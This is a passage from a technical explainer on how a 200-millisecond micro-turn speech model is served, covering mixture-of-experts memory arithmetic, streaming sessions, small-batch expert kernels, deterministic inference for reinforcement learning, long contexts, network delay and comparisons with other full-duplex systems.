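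Inkling-Small's hardware requirements are close to the calculated figure. Its model card lists a minimum of 600 GB of GPU memory at two bytes per parameter, and four Nvidia B300 GPUs or eight H200s can provide that. A version that stores most parameters in about half a byte each needs 180 GB and can run on a single B300. The lab hasn't said which precision or hardware it uses for TML-Interaction-Small.

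### Why a 200-millisecond deadline favors few active parameters

If a text chatbot runs at half speed, its user waits longer for the answer, but a micro-turn model that can't keep up falls further behind with every chunk. More GPUs can provide the memory for a large total number of parameters, but using more parameters at a time adds computation to every step.

Memory speed usually limits decoding. An H200 can read about 4.8 terabytes per second, so eight of them can read about 38. If they shared the work perfectly, reading the active weights for one token would take 0.6 milliseconds for the MoE and 14.4 for the dense model of the same size.

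The lab hasn't said how many tokens the model generates in each chunk. If it needed four steps, one for each 50 milliseconds of speech, reading the weights would take 2.5 milliseconds with the MoE and 58 with the dense model. The dense model could still keep up with one user, but it would exceed the 50 milliseconds that the earlier estimate of reaction times left for all computation, even without counting the time to process input.

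Real systems are slower than this. Hugging Face reports that Inkling-Small runs at 140 tokens per second for a single user on eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, or about 7 milliseconds per token. Those GPUs have slower memory than H200s, but that alone doesn't explain the difference. At that speed, four steps would take 29 milliseconds, which leaves some time for reading input and producing sound.

Other sparse models activate a similar proportion of their parameters. The Inkling-Small model card lists 17 billion of 397 billion for Qwen3.5 and 13 billion of 284 billion for DeepSeek V4 Flash, both built for turn-based use. Arcee Trinity Large activates 13 billion of 400 billion, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Sparse models are popular because they reduce computation, which is useful with or without a 200-millisecond deadline. The deadline therefore more likely influenced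 the lab's choice of a small model than its choice of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model.

### Why the saving shrinks when many tokens arrive together

A server usually processes several users' tokens in one step, so that it can read each weight once and use it for all of them. Every token needs the same weights in a dense model, but tokens in an MoE may need different experts, and the server has to read every expert that any of them needs.

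Suppose each token's six experts are a random choice from the 256. The chance that a given token doesn't need a given expert is then 250/256, and for n tokens the average number of experts in use is

256 × (1 − (250/256)ⁿ)

With Inkling-Small's layout and two bytes per parameter, the amount the server has to read grows quickly:

| Tokens in one step | Experts in use per layer | Weights to read | Saving over a dense 276-billion model |
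|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 24 GB | 23 times |
| 8 | 44 | 101 GB | 5.5 times |
| 32 | 136 | 286 GB | 1.9 times |
| 128 | 244 | 503 GB | 1.1 times |

With 128 tokens in a step, the server has to read nearly the whole model. Sharing a step still reduces the data read per token, since eight tokens together need about 13 GB each instead of 24 GB. But sharing helps a dense model much more, so the MoE loses most of its advantage in memory traffic.

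One user with a camera can have the same effect. With Inkling's image settings and ten 640-by-480 frames a second, each chunk has about 196 input tokens, enough to involve 99% of the experts if experts are chosen at random. Patches of the same wall or tabletop probably go to some of the same experts, so the real share may be lower.

The MoE still saves arithmetic because each token passes through only a few experts. Ten such users would send 1,960 tokens every 200 milliseconds. A dense model would need about 1,080 trillion operations to process them, which would take eight H200s about 137 milliseconds at their peak speed of nearly 1,000 trillion operations per second each. The MoE would need 47 trillion operations, which would take 6 milliseconds. Reading all its weights would take about 14 milliseconds, so memory bandwidth would limit its speed, but most of the 200 milliseconds would remain.

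Uneven use of the experts can reduce this advantage. If the experts are on different GPUs and many tokens are routed to the same one, the other GPUs have to wait for the busiest to finish before the next layer can start. Balancing the experts during training makes this less likely, but a small group of similar conversations could still overload a few experts. The lab uses special code to run the experts on the small batches that live conversation produces.

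### The limit on model size

When it announced TML-Interaction-Small, Thinking Machines Lab said its larger pretrained models were "currently too slow to serve in this setting". It expected interactivity to improve with scale and planned to release larger models later in 2026.

The lab didn't name the larger models. Inkling, with 975 billion parameters and 41 billion active, is an obvious candidate. According to Latent Space, the lab's John Schulman said Inkling's pretraining began in the winter before the May announcement. Inkling needs 82 billion operations per token, 3.4 times as many as TML-Interaction-Small, and its weights take up nearly 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

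Those figures alone don't explain why such a model would be too slow. Latent Space also reports that the vLLM team got up to 380 tokens per second per user from Inkling on four GB200 chips, using the model's ability to draft several tokens at once. That would be 76 tokens every 200 milliseconds, far more than the four assumed here for speech. But that speed is for text, while a live system would also have to read new input five times a second and generate sound. The figure also dates from two months after the lab's statement. The problem could also be cost, since a large model might meet the deadline for a few users but not for enough of them to justify the hardware. The lab's one sentence doesn't make clear whether the problem is speed or cost.

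It is also unclear how much a larger model would improve interaction. The closest public comparison is between Inkling and Inkling-Small. On the three audio tests in the model card, Inkling scores only 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points higher. The gap is much wider on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, where Inkling scores 43.9% and Inkling-Small 20.6%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, Inkling-Small scores slightly higher, at 31.6% against 29.7%.

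The two models differ in more than size. Inkling-Small began training later, with a different data mix and an improved recipe, and for part of its later training Inkling served as a teacher, scoring the text that Inkling-Small generated. The tests also don't measure when a model speaks. Still, the results suggest that a larger interaction model would recall more facts, but they give little reason to expect it to understand speech much better.

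A model's total parameter count can also grow faster than its active count. In November, Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a model with 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. It has more than twice as many total parameters as Inkling-Small but uses only 42% more computation per token. An interaction model that grew in the same way could store much more without taking much longer per token, though it would need more GPU memory. Inkling 2 Small can't serve as an interaction model because it doesn't support audio, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. As of early December, the lab did not appear to have released a larger interaction model.

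### Is Inkling-Small the same model underneath?

The lab released Inkling-Small on 30 July 2026, eleven weeks after it previewed TML-Interaction-Small. The two models have the same parameter totals and take the same kinds of sound and image input, but Inkling-Small produces only text.

The matching totals make it plausible that the two models are related. One lab would be unlikely to reach the same two figures twice by separate routes, even though many labs build models of about this size. The lab could have trained one base network and developed it in two directions, or used the same layout for two separate training runs, which would have let its engineers reuse much of their code. A speech output module with a few hundred million parameters would be too small to change the rounded totals.

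The lab doesn't appear to have said that TML-Interaction-Small and Inkling-Small share a base. Its July announcement of Inkling mentions the interaction preview only as earlier work, alongside the lab's fine-tuning platform and research. The lab trained the interaction model from scratch, so it probably didn't add speech to a finished text model. It could still have made Inkling-Small by removing the speech output from an earlier version of the interaction model.

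The match is therefore only suggestive evidence of how TML-Interaction-Small is built. The lab hasn't published how many layers or experts the model has, or how many experts each token uses, so even the 6-of-256 choice may be different.

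## How does the software keep up with a new chunk every 200 milliseconds?

The arithmetic for one user should take only part of each 200-millisecond micro-turn. But a server also does preparatory work for every request, and a micro-turn model makes five requests a second throughout the session. To reduce this overhead, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the parts of its serving software that handle small requests.

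### The cost of a small request

Developers designed most serving software for requests that arrive complete and fairly seldom. The open-source server SGLang is a typical example. According to *SGLang RadixCache & Memory Management*, an analysis of its source code, SGLang stores the keys and values from earlier requests in a tree, so that requests with the same opening can share them. For each new request, it follows these steps:

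1. It compares the request's tokens with the tree to find the longest opening it has already processed.
2. It marks that part of the tree as in use, which protects it from deletion.
3. It reserves a slot for the request and memory for the new keys and values.
4. It runs the model on the remaining tokens and generates the output.
5. It adds the new entries to the tree, frees any duplicates and removes the mark.

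Only the fourth step advances the conversation, and it too has a fixed overhead. One pass through a large model runs hundreds of small GPU programs, called kernels, which the CPU has to start. With a long prompt, each kernel runs long enough for the CPU to prepare the next one, but with only a few tokens, the GPU finishes early and has to wait for the CPU.

A server can avoid much of this waiting with a CUDA graph, a recording of many kernels that the GPU replays on a single command. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that CUDA graphs raised the output of an 8-billion-parameter model from 442 to 1,246 tokens per second. Prefill is harder to record than decode because its input size varies. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Inkling, a Frontier Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that recording the whole prefill instead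 of most of it made small prefills 14–17% faster and large ones hardly faster.

A fixed overhead per request takes up more of the server's time when it handles requests more often. Assume an overhead of 20 milliseconds, the figure used earlier to compare chunk lengths. A text chatbot that receives a message every 30 seconds would spend less than 0.1% of its time on overhead, while a micro-turn model would spend 10%. Over a ten-minute conversation, the overhead would total 0.4 seconds for the chatbot and one minute for the micro-turn model.

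More users make this worse. If one CPU process handled the overhead for one request at a time, a few users could occupy it completely:

| Assumed overhead per request | Overhead per second for one user | Users who would fill the whole second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 5 ms | 200 |
| 5 ms | 25 ms | 40 |
| 20 ms | 100 ms | 10 |
| 50 ms | 250 ms | 4 |

Real servers do some of this work for several requests together, or while the GPU is busy, so the limit is less strict than the table suggests.

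An ordinary request also has to contain the whole conversation so far, because the server finds the stored keys and values by comparing tokens. Suppose each micro-turn adds four audio tokens from the user and four from the model. After ten minutes the conversation has 24,000 tokens, and each request would resend nearly all of them to add four new ones. By then the server would have received about 36 million tokens in total. With the cache, the model wouldn't have to process the resent tokens again, but the server would still have to check them.

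### Streaming sessions

The lab solves this with streaming sessions. The user's device still sends each 200-millisecond chunk as a separate request, but the server keeps one sequence in GPU memory for the whole session and appends each chunk to it. So the server doesn't have to look up the conversation, keep reallocating memory, or recompute the records of where everything is stored. Each request contains only new input, so requests don't get longer as the conversation does.

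The lab contributed a version of this feature to SGLang. NVIDIA's *SGLang for Agentic Workloads* describes how SGLang's streaming sessions behave, though it is written for developers whose AI agents start short-lived "subagents" to do research or write code. The guide doesn't mention Thinking Machines, but the feature has the same name and works as the lab describes.

The first request in a session goes through the ordinary tree, so it can reuse stored keys and values for any instructions it shares with other sessions. For later requests, SGLang skips the tree and restores the cache from the session's own slot. This lookup takes the same time however long the conversation is.

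In return, the session can only grow at the end, so the server can't branch it, rewind it or drop the model's previous output. A micro-turn sequence also grows only at the end, so the restriction usually causes no problems. However, OpenAI's server trims the unheard part of a reply after an interruption, and a session like this doesn't allow that. If some of TML-Interaction-Small's speech were lost on the way to the user, the session would keep it in the sequence as though the user had heard it.

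Sessions also tie up memory. When SGLang runs short of memory, it normally deletes the cache entries that have gone unused the longest, but it can't delete a session's cache this way. It frees that memory only when the client closes the session or sends nothing for a set time, 300 seconds by default. A micro-turn client sends chunks even when the room is silent, so it never reaches that limit, and an assistant left on all day would occupy GPU memory all day. Every request in a session also has to go to the same server, which makes it harder to move users away from a busy machine.

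NVIDIA labels its session controls experimental. They require SGLang 0.5.11 or later, and the operator has to turn them on. They differ from SGLang's session-aware radix caching, which only labels cache entries as belonging to a session. With that caching, each request must still contain the full prompt, according to SGLang's documentation.

The rival server vLLM has its own method for streaming input. The first chunk creates a long-lived "anchor request", and chunks that arrive while the model is busy wait in a queue. If the first chunk is the tokens ABC, the model generates XY and the next chunk is DE, the sequence becomes ABCXDE. The server drops Y because the model has just generated it and hasn't yet computed its keys and values. An application that needs Y has to send it back with the next chunk, as Mistral AI's Voxtral Realtime does. A micro-turn model that represented each chunk of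 speech as four tokens would lose a quarter of the record of its own speech if the dropped tokens weren't sent back.

### Running the experts on a few tokens

Small batches cause a similar problem inside the model's expert layers. Servers usually run these layers with a grouped matrix multiplication (grouped GEMM). The software sorts the tokens by expert, runs each expert on all its tokens together, and puts the results back in their original order. This works well when many tokens share each expert.

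With a handful of tokens, there is almost nothing to group. The table uses Inkling-Small's layout, in which each token goes to six of 256 experts, again assuming the experts are chosen at random.

| Tokens in one step | Token–expert pairs | Experts in use | Tokens per expert in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 24 | 23 | 1.0 |
| 32 | 192 | 136 | 1.4 |
| 196 | 1,176 | 254 | 4.6 |
| 1,960 | 11,760 | 256 | 46 |

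*Better MoE model inference with warp decode* (Wright, Cassano and Zhang) counts eight stages in the conventional method, five of which only rearrange data. The software also pads each expert's list of tokens to a standard size. If that size were 16 rows, a step with four tokens would process about 370 rows, of which 24 would hold real data.

The lab uses a "gather+gemv" method instead. For each token, the kernel gathers the weights of the experts that token uses and multiplies each weight matrix by the token's vector. "Gemv" stands for general matrix-vector multiplication. If two tokens share an expert, the GPU may read the same weights twice, but this rarely happens with four tokens.

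The lab cites earlier work by PyTorch and by Cursor, the coding-tool company where Wright and his co-authors developed their version. Their version divides the work by output instead of by expert. Each warp, a group of 32 processing lanes on the GPU, computes one number of the output. It reads the relevant weights from all eight of the token's experts, keeps a running total and writes the result to memory once. On Nvidia's B200 GPUs, this raised decoding throughput by a factor of 1.84. It also made the results 1.4 times closer to a high-precision calculation, because it skipped a step that rounded the intermediate values.

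Thinking Machines Lab hasn't published the gain from its own kernels. Cursor's figure is for decoding, and Wright and colleagues still recommend the conventional method for prefill and large batches. A chunk with only sound is small enough for gather+gemv in both prefill and decoding. A chunk with 196 tokens, most of them from a camera, sends four or five tokens to each expert, so grouping them to share the expert's weights might be faster. The lab could switch between the two methods according to chunk size, but it mentions only gather+gemv.

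Dividing the model among several GPUs adds another fixed delay. Each GPU computes part of a layer's result, and the GPUs then exchange and add their parts before the next layer can start. For Inkling, vLLM cut the time for each exchange at batch size 1 from 40 microseconds to 8. A model with 42 layers and two exchanges per layer would need 84 exchanges in every pass. With one prefill and four decode steps per micro-turn, the exchanges would take about 17 milliseconds in total at 40 microseconds each, or about 3 milliseconds at 8.

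### Why training and generation disagree

Developers often train a model partly by reinforcement learning. The model generates replies, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One piece of software, the sampler, generates the replies, much as a live server would, and another, the trainer, calculates how to change the model's parameters. Both run the same model, so they should give each token the same probability, but the probabilities differ slightly because computers round their results as they add.

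A computer that kept only three significant digits would get two different answers when adding 1,000, 4 and 4:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000 + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,000 + 8 = 1,010

In the first line, each 4 is too small to change the rounded total, but in the second, the two 4s together are large enough. The exact answer is 1,008. GPUs work in binary and usually keep more digits, but they round in the same way. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example with eight numbers that should add up to zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

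Such differences can arise in language models because the order of addition changes when the batch size changes. When there are many rows to add up, each GPU core can handle whole rows by itself, but when there are few, the kernel may divide each row among several cores to keep them busy and then combine the partial sums. The post shows that a common explanation, that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, isn't the main cause, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time.

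A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. The lab gave a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the software set to choose the most probable token at every step, and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 responses, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab replaced the kernels with ones that always add in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical.

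A sampler and a trainer differ from each other much more than a single server does from one moment to the next. vLLM (2025) notes that they typically run completely different kernels, because a sampler works on small batches and a trainer on large ones. The difference is extreme for a micro-turn model. In five minutes of conversation, the sampler would run 1,500 small prefills and, at four tokens per chunk, 6,000 decode steps, while the trainer could process the recorded conversation in a single pass.

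The mismatch matters because reinforcement learning usually assumes that the replies came from the model it is adjusting. If the probabilities differ, the replies in effect came from a slightly different model, and the training becomes "off-policy". A trainer can compensate by weighting each token by

weight = trainer's probability / sampler's probability

If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.505 and the sampler gave it 0.500, the weight is 1.01. If every token in a reply had that weight, the weights would multiply to 2.7 after 100 tokens and 145 after 500. Real errors go in both directions and partly cancel, so the product is usually less extreme. *Native Interaction Models* points out that when the sampler and trainer match exactly, the weight is always 1.

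The lab's 2025 post compared three ways of training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. With no correction, the reward collapsed partway through, with a spike in the training loss around step 318. With the correction weights, training went smoothly, although the sampler and trainer still differed slightly. Training also went smoothly when the sampler and trainer matched exactly throughout.

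An exact match prevented the collapse, but so did the ordinary correction. The post doesn't show that a match produces a better model. Zhang, Ding and colleagues report faster progress and higher rewards after they removed a further source of mismatch, which suggests that a match sometimes does. The lab also gives debugging as a more practical reason for an exact match. If two programs are supposed to agree to the last bit, any difference between them indicates a mistake, which could go unnoticed if small differences were normal.

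### Fixing the order of addition

A kernel is batch-invariant if it gives each item the same result regardless of how many other items it processes at the same time. The simplest way to make matrix multiplication batch-invariant is to use one configuration for every batch size. The lab's first version was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library, and the gap was larger for very small batches, which are mostly what a micro-turn model produces.

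Attention is harder, because each new token has to combine values from the whole conversation. Some kernels process the stored tokens and the new ones separately. With 80 tokens in the cache, 48 new ones and blocks of 32, such a kernel needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. Processing all 128 tokens together takes four blocks, so the additions happen in a different order. A micro-turn model would run into this problem constantly, because it adds a few tokens to a long cache in every step. The lab solves it by putting the new keys and values into the cache first and then treating everything as one sequence.

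The kernel must also divide a long cache among the GPU's cores, a technique called Split-KV. The usual method chooses the number of parts based on how many cores are free, so a cache of 10,000 tokens might become four parts of 2,500 at one moment and five of 2,000 at another. The lab instead fixes the size of each part, for example at 4,096 tokens, counting from the start of the sequence. The same cache is then always divided into parts of 4,096, 4,096 and 1,808 tokens, in both prefill and decode. As the conversation continues, only the last part grows, and a new one starts when it is full.

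A fixed size works only if the rest of the server uses it too. LMSYS found that SGLang, which processes a limited number of tokens per step, cut long prompts wherever it reached the limit. With two prompts of 6,000 tokens and a limit of 8,192, it would cut the second prompt after 2,192 tokens, so the position of the cut depended on the length of the first prompt. For deterministic runs, SGLang now cuts only at multiples of the fixed size.

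The last source of variation is communication between the GPUs, which add their partial results together. Thinking Machines Lab uses NVLS, an Nvidia feature that performs these additions in the switch connecting the GPUs. On Blackwell chips, it always gives the same result. The lab also made the results match when the trainer and sampler divide the model among GPUs in somewhat different ways. Zhang and colleagues solved a similar mismatch, between systems that split each layer over different numbers of GPUs, by adding the parts in a fixed tree-shaped order.

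The slowdown from making the software deterministic has shrunk quickly. In the lab's 2025 test, a task that took 26 seconds with standard software took 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with a better attention kernel, which is about 62% slower than standard. Within two weeks, LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to 34%, but still recommended the method mainly for debugging. The lab reports a slowdown of less than 5% for the interaction model's whole system. For a time, the deterministic version was faster than the standard one because its new communication kernels were quicker.

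These percentages come from different models, hardware and workloads, so they don't measure progress precisely. The lab's latest figure is also relative to its own software, which it hasn't released in full. But an overhead of 5% would add only 2.5 milliseconds to 50 milliseconds of computation, keeping the total well under the 200 milliseconds of a micro-turn.

A company that only wants to run a finished model may still prefer speed. For Inkling, vLLM chooses the number of attention splits based on batch size and cache length, which the lab avoids doing. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) proposes a different compromise, storing the weights at 16 bits but calculating with 32. This makes the rounding errors smaller without controlling the order of addition.

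### Long conversations

A streaming session grows by 300 micro-turns a minute, or 18,000 an hour. The number of tokens depends mostly on the camera. The table again assumes eight audio tokens per micro-turn, along with Inkling's image settings and 640-by-480 video. It compares the totals with Inkling's maximum context of a million tokens. The lab hasn't published the limit for TML-Interaction-Small.

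| Input | Tokens per minute | Tokens per hour | Time to reach 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 2,400 | 144,000 | 6.9 hours |
| Sound and 2 frames per second | 13,920 | 835,200 | 72 minutes |
| Sound and 10 frames per second | 60,000 | 3.6 million | 17 minutes |

Memory could run out before the context window is full. The 70-billion-parameter model described earlier needs 320 KiB per token. At that rate, an hour of audio would need 44 GiB for one user, and an hour of video at ten frames a second would need more than a terabyte. TML-Interaction-Small may need much less per token, but the total would still rise with every chunk.

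One remedy is sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. The server can then discard older keys and values, so the memory stops growing. vLLM recommends this design for very long streams. Inkling uses it in 55 of its 66 layers and lets the other 11 attend to the whole context, which would cut the growth in memory to about a sixth. If TML-Interaction-Small has a similar mix, sessions could last much longer, but the full-context layers would still use up the memory eventually.

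A model may also use a very long context less reliably. vLLM tested whether Inkling could find a fact hidden in a long input. Inkling found it 99% of the time with up to 221,000 tokens, 81% with between 586,000 and 805,000, and 71% with 878,000. Results at the greatest lengths varied from run to run. Based on the table, 221,000 tokens is an hour and a half of sound but less than four minutes with the faster camera.

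The lab says its design handles short and medium sessions well, but it is still working on very long ones. The server could replace old material with a summary, but it would have to open a new session and process the summary along with the latest part of the conversation. Such an edit would invalidate the cache, and SGLang's streaming sessions don't allow it.

If that came to 10,000 tokens, eight H200 GPUs at peak speed would need about 30 milliseconds, not counting attention, and the user might not notice. For 100,000 tokens they would need 300 milliseconds, longer than a micro-turn. The server could prepare the new session in the background and switch to it when ready. Deciding what to keep is harder, because a user might ask about something the camera showed 40 minutes earlier that nobody mentioned at the time.

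### Late and lost chunks

Faster kernels don't help when the network delays a chunk. The server can wait for the chunk, which delays the model's reaction to everything that follows, or continue without it, which may cause the model to miss a word. The server can't insert the chunk in its proper place later, because it can only add to the end of the session. The lab hasn't said which option its server uses.

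In *The Model in the Middle*, Liu, Li and Qiu (2026) measured how the network affects interruptions. They timed how long a demonstration of MiniCPM-o 4.5, an open full-duplex model, that used voice-activity detection took to respond when a user interrupted.

| Network | Bandwidth | Round trip | Variation in delay | Response to an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20 Mbps | 20 ms | 0 ms | 0.54 s |
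| Constrained | 10 Mbps | 40 ms | 5 ms | 0.69 s |
| Limited | 5 Mbps | 80 ms | 10 ms | 1.20 s |
| Bad | 2.5 Mbps | 160 ms | 20 ms | 5.04 s |

The round trip was only 140 milliseconds longer on the worst network than on the best, but the response took 4.5 seconds longer. Most of the extra delay probably came from data waiting to get through the slower connection. Meanwhile, the model kept answering a question the user had already abandoned. A bad connection degrades the picture and sound, as it would on an ordinary video call, but it also changes what the model says, because the model generates its speech from outdated input.

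Liu and colleagues propose a system called CONFLUX, in which the user's device, the network software and the model server share information about each chunk. When sending, the device treats each kind of input differently. Speech is urgent, while a newer video frame can replace an older one, so the device can lower the video resolution before it reduces the sound quality.

The server gives each chunk a priority that depends on whether it might change the conversation, how well the session has been going and how bad the connection is. Servers often hold requests briefly to process several together. CONFLUX does this for routine chunks, but it processes the group immediately if their combined priority passes a threshold or if any of them becomes urgent. It would therefore quickly process an interruption from a user with a poor connection, but might hold a routine video frame.

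On the receiving side, the device adjusts how much speech it stores before it starts to play a reply. The rule is

- if the delay is above an upper limit, multiply the buffer by γ
- if the delay is below a lower limit, shorten the buffer by δ
- otherwise, leave it unchanged

Here γ is greater than 1, and the buffer has a minimum and a maximum length. With a γ of 1.5 and a δ of 10 milliseconds, one bad reading would lengthen a 100-millisecond buffer to 150 milliseconds, and five good readings would bring it back to 100. The device lengthens the buffer quickly and shortens it slowly, which avoids gaps in the speech but adds some delay.

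In an early test on four simulated networks, CONFLUX began its replies after 1.4 to 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 to 5.4 seconds for the original demonstration. The delay was 21% shorter on the best network and 74% shorter on the worst. Chunks of speech arrived less than 10 milliseconds late on average, compared with 46 to 94 milliseconds for the original. The test used one model on one GPU, and the results don't separate the effects of the three changes.

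Some of these ideas would suit TML-Interaction-Small better than others. CONFLUX's example settings use chunks of half a second to two seconds, which give the server time to delay a request. Even a 50-millisecond delay would use up a quarter of a 200-millisecond chunk. CONFLUX also sets a new playback buffer at the start of each reply, whereas a micro-turn model sends an unbroken stream of chunks. The device could still adjust the buffer while the model is silent, since nobody would notice a slightly longer or shorter pause.

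Reducing video quality before audio quality would be useful at any chunk length. It would also complement the lab's plan to train the model to handle delayed input. A model trained with missing chunks could learn to ask the user to repeat lost words.

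## How do other full-duplex systems divide time?

Every full-duplex system has to feed one network two simultaneous streams, the user's and its own. The survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) describes two main solutions. Dual-channel, or parallel-stream, models take in a moment from both streams in a single step. Time-multiplexed models cut the streams into chunks and alternate between them. TML-Interaction-Small is time-multiplexed, and most of the ideas behind its micro-turns had appeared in other systems before Thinking Machines Lab announced it in May 2026.

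### Moshi takes in both streams at once

The best-known parallel-stream model is Moshi, which the research lab Kyutai introduced in 2024. *TASTE2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) credits it with the first demonstration of real-time full-duplex conversation. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) presents the model as a replacement for the cascade and attributes the cascade's delays of several seconds to its many components.

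Moshi divides time into frames of 80 milliseconds, and a codec called Mimi turns each frame of sound into eight codes. According to *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025), each code has 2,048 possible values. Storing one takes 11 bits, so a second of speech comes to

12.5 frames × 8 codes × 11 bits = 1,100 bits

The first code mostly carries what the person said, and the other seven add acoustic detail.

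A transformer that writes one token at a time would need eight tokens for each frame's eight codes. Lu and colleagues calculate that ten seconds of speech, or 125 frames, would take 1,000 tokens. Moshi uses two transformers instead. As *RetroThinker* (2026) explains, the first runs once per frame. It takes in the user's audio, Moshi's own audio and a text version of Moshi's words, then predicts the next text token. A second, smaller transformer then predicts the eight codes for Moshi's audio.

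The text improves the quality of what Moshi says. But speech has far fewer words than frames, so most entries in the text stream are padding. In this invented example, Moshi says "at seven" while the user says "no":

| Time | User's sound | Moshi's text | Moshi's sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–80 ms | silence | "at" | "a–" |
| 80–160 ms | silence | padding | "–t" |
| 160–240 ms | "n–" | "seven" | "se–" |
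| 240–320 ms | "–o" | padding | "–v–" |
| 320–400 ms | silence | padding | "–en" |

Each row is one step of the larger transformer, so overlapping speech needs no special treatment. The sequence also grows slowly, by 750 steps per minute in Moshi, while a micro-turn model with eight audio tokens per micro-turn would add 2,400 tokens per minute. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) gives Moshi's theoretical delay as 160 milliseconds, the length of two frames, and its practical delay as 200 milliseconds on an Nvidia L4 GPU.

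Fixed slots suit sound because every frame produces the same number of codes. Video is less regular, since a chunk may contain many image patches or none. Interleaved chunks can be any length, which is probably one reason systems with video tend to use them. Parallel streams can also accommodate vision. *DIVE* (2026), a paper on testing full-duplex systems with visual input, mentions MoshiVis, which adds visual context to duplex speech.

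### Interleaved chunks before 2026

Zhang, Chen and colleagues adapted existing language models to take in new input while answering in *Beyond the Turn-Based Game* (2024). Their method cuts the user's messages and the model's replies into time slices and alternates them. They borrowed the idea from time-division multiplexing in telecommunications, where several signals share a line by taking very short turns.

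The resulting model, MiniCPM-Duplex, worked on text. *Enabling Real-Time Conversations with Minimal Training Costs* (2024), which proposes a similar model, calls this kind of processing "pseudo-simultaneous". The term seems fair, since the network is either reading or writing at any instant. It also applies to TML-Interaction-Small.

Veluri, Peloquin and colleagues (2024) did the same for speech in *Beyond Turn-Based Interfaces*. They reasoned that ordinary language models don't track time, so they built time information into Llama3-8b, an existing text model, to keep it in step with a real clock, according to the University of Washington's *Our work on full duplex dialogue agents to appear at EMNLP 2024*. The resulting model, SyncLLM, alternates fixed-length chunks much as TML-Interaction-Small does.

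To handle network delay, SyncLLM also predicts the user's next chunk and continues before the real one arrives. The prediction should usually be good when the user is silent or halfway through a word. It will rarely include an interruption, so the model could keep talking for another chunk after the user has cut in. This may be why Lu and colleagues complain that chunk-aligned systems generate speech past the point where a user interrupts. Thinking Machines Lab hasn't described any such prediction in its own model.

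OmniFlatten also puts everything into one sequence. According to Chen and colleagues, training starts with the speech and text of both speakers, and the developers then remove the text in stages to reduce the delay.

### MiniCPM-o 4.5 adds video

The closest predecessor came out a month before the lab's announcement. Cui, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniCPM-o 4.5*, describe an open model with 9 billion parameters that watches, listens and speaks at the same time. Several of them had also worked on MiniCPM-Duplex. They write each chunk k as

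gₖ = [vₖ; aₖ; oₖ]

where v stands for the video tokens, a for the audio tokens and o for the model's output. The full sequence is g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on. The model reads the new video and sound before it generates anything, and if it has nothing to say, its output is a single "listen" token. Because it makes this choice in every chunk, it can also speak without a request, for example to give a reminder or comment on what the camera shows.

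MiniCPM-o 4.5 divides time in a very similar way to micro-turns, except that its chunks last one second instead of 200 milliseconds. Its components differ more from those of TML-Interaction-Small. It has separate encoders for images and sound, with about 0.4 and 0.3 billion parameters respectively. Its main network writes only text, at three or four tokens per second, and small decoders turn that text into speech.

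Cui and colleagues also tested shorter chunks, including 200 milliseconds:

| Chunk length | AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | IFEval (precise instructions) | SDQA (spoken questions) | MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 3.56 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 s | 1.22 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 s | 2.40 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

Scores fall sharply on every test when chunks shrink from 1 second to 0.2 seconds. On MMLU, the model with the shortest chunks scored only slightly above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four answers. Cui and colleagues conclude that very short chunks give the model too little information to make stable decisions and produce coherent output, and they chose 1-second chunks.

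That result looks bad for a 200-millisecond design, but part of the problem may be specific to models that write text. At three or four text tokens per second, a 200-millisecond chunk has room for less than one. MiniCPM-o 4.5 also has to produce a "listen" or "speak" token in each chunk, so these would outnumber the text tokens. TML-Interaction-Small generates sound directly, and 200 milliseconds of speech is a substantial output. MiniCPM-o 4.5 also started from a finished text model, Qwen3-8B, which had learned to write in unbroken passages. The result doesn't show that short chunks would harm every model, but it is a reason to want a similar comparison from Thinking Machines Lab.

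Two smaller design choices also raised the MMLU score in the same tests. Marking the border between chunks with a special token raised it from 0.45 to 0.56, and having the model choose between listening and speaking before choosing any words raised it further, to 0.65. This supports Pan and colleagues' view that a model should separate the decision to speak from the choice of words, although here one network still makes both. The lab hasn't said whether TML-Interaction-Small uses either design.

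A text-writing model must also keep its text from getting ahead of its speech. Cui and colleagues trained MiniCPM-o 4.5 to adjust how much it writes in each chunk so that the speech can catch up. If it writes 1.4 seconds' worth of words in one chunk, it should write only about 0.6 seconds' worth in the next. They also let it hold back the sound of the last few words in each chunk, because a word's pronunciation can depend on what follows, as with "the" in "the apple" and "the car".

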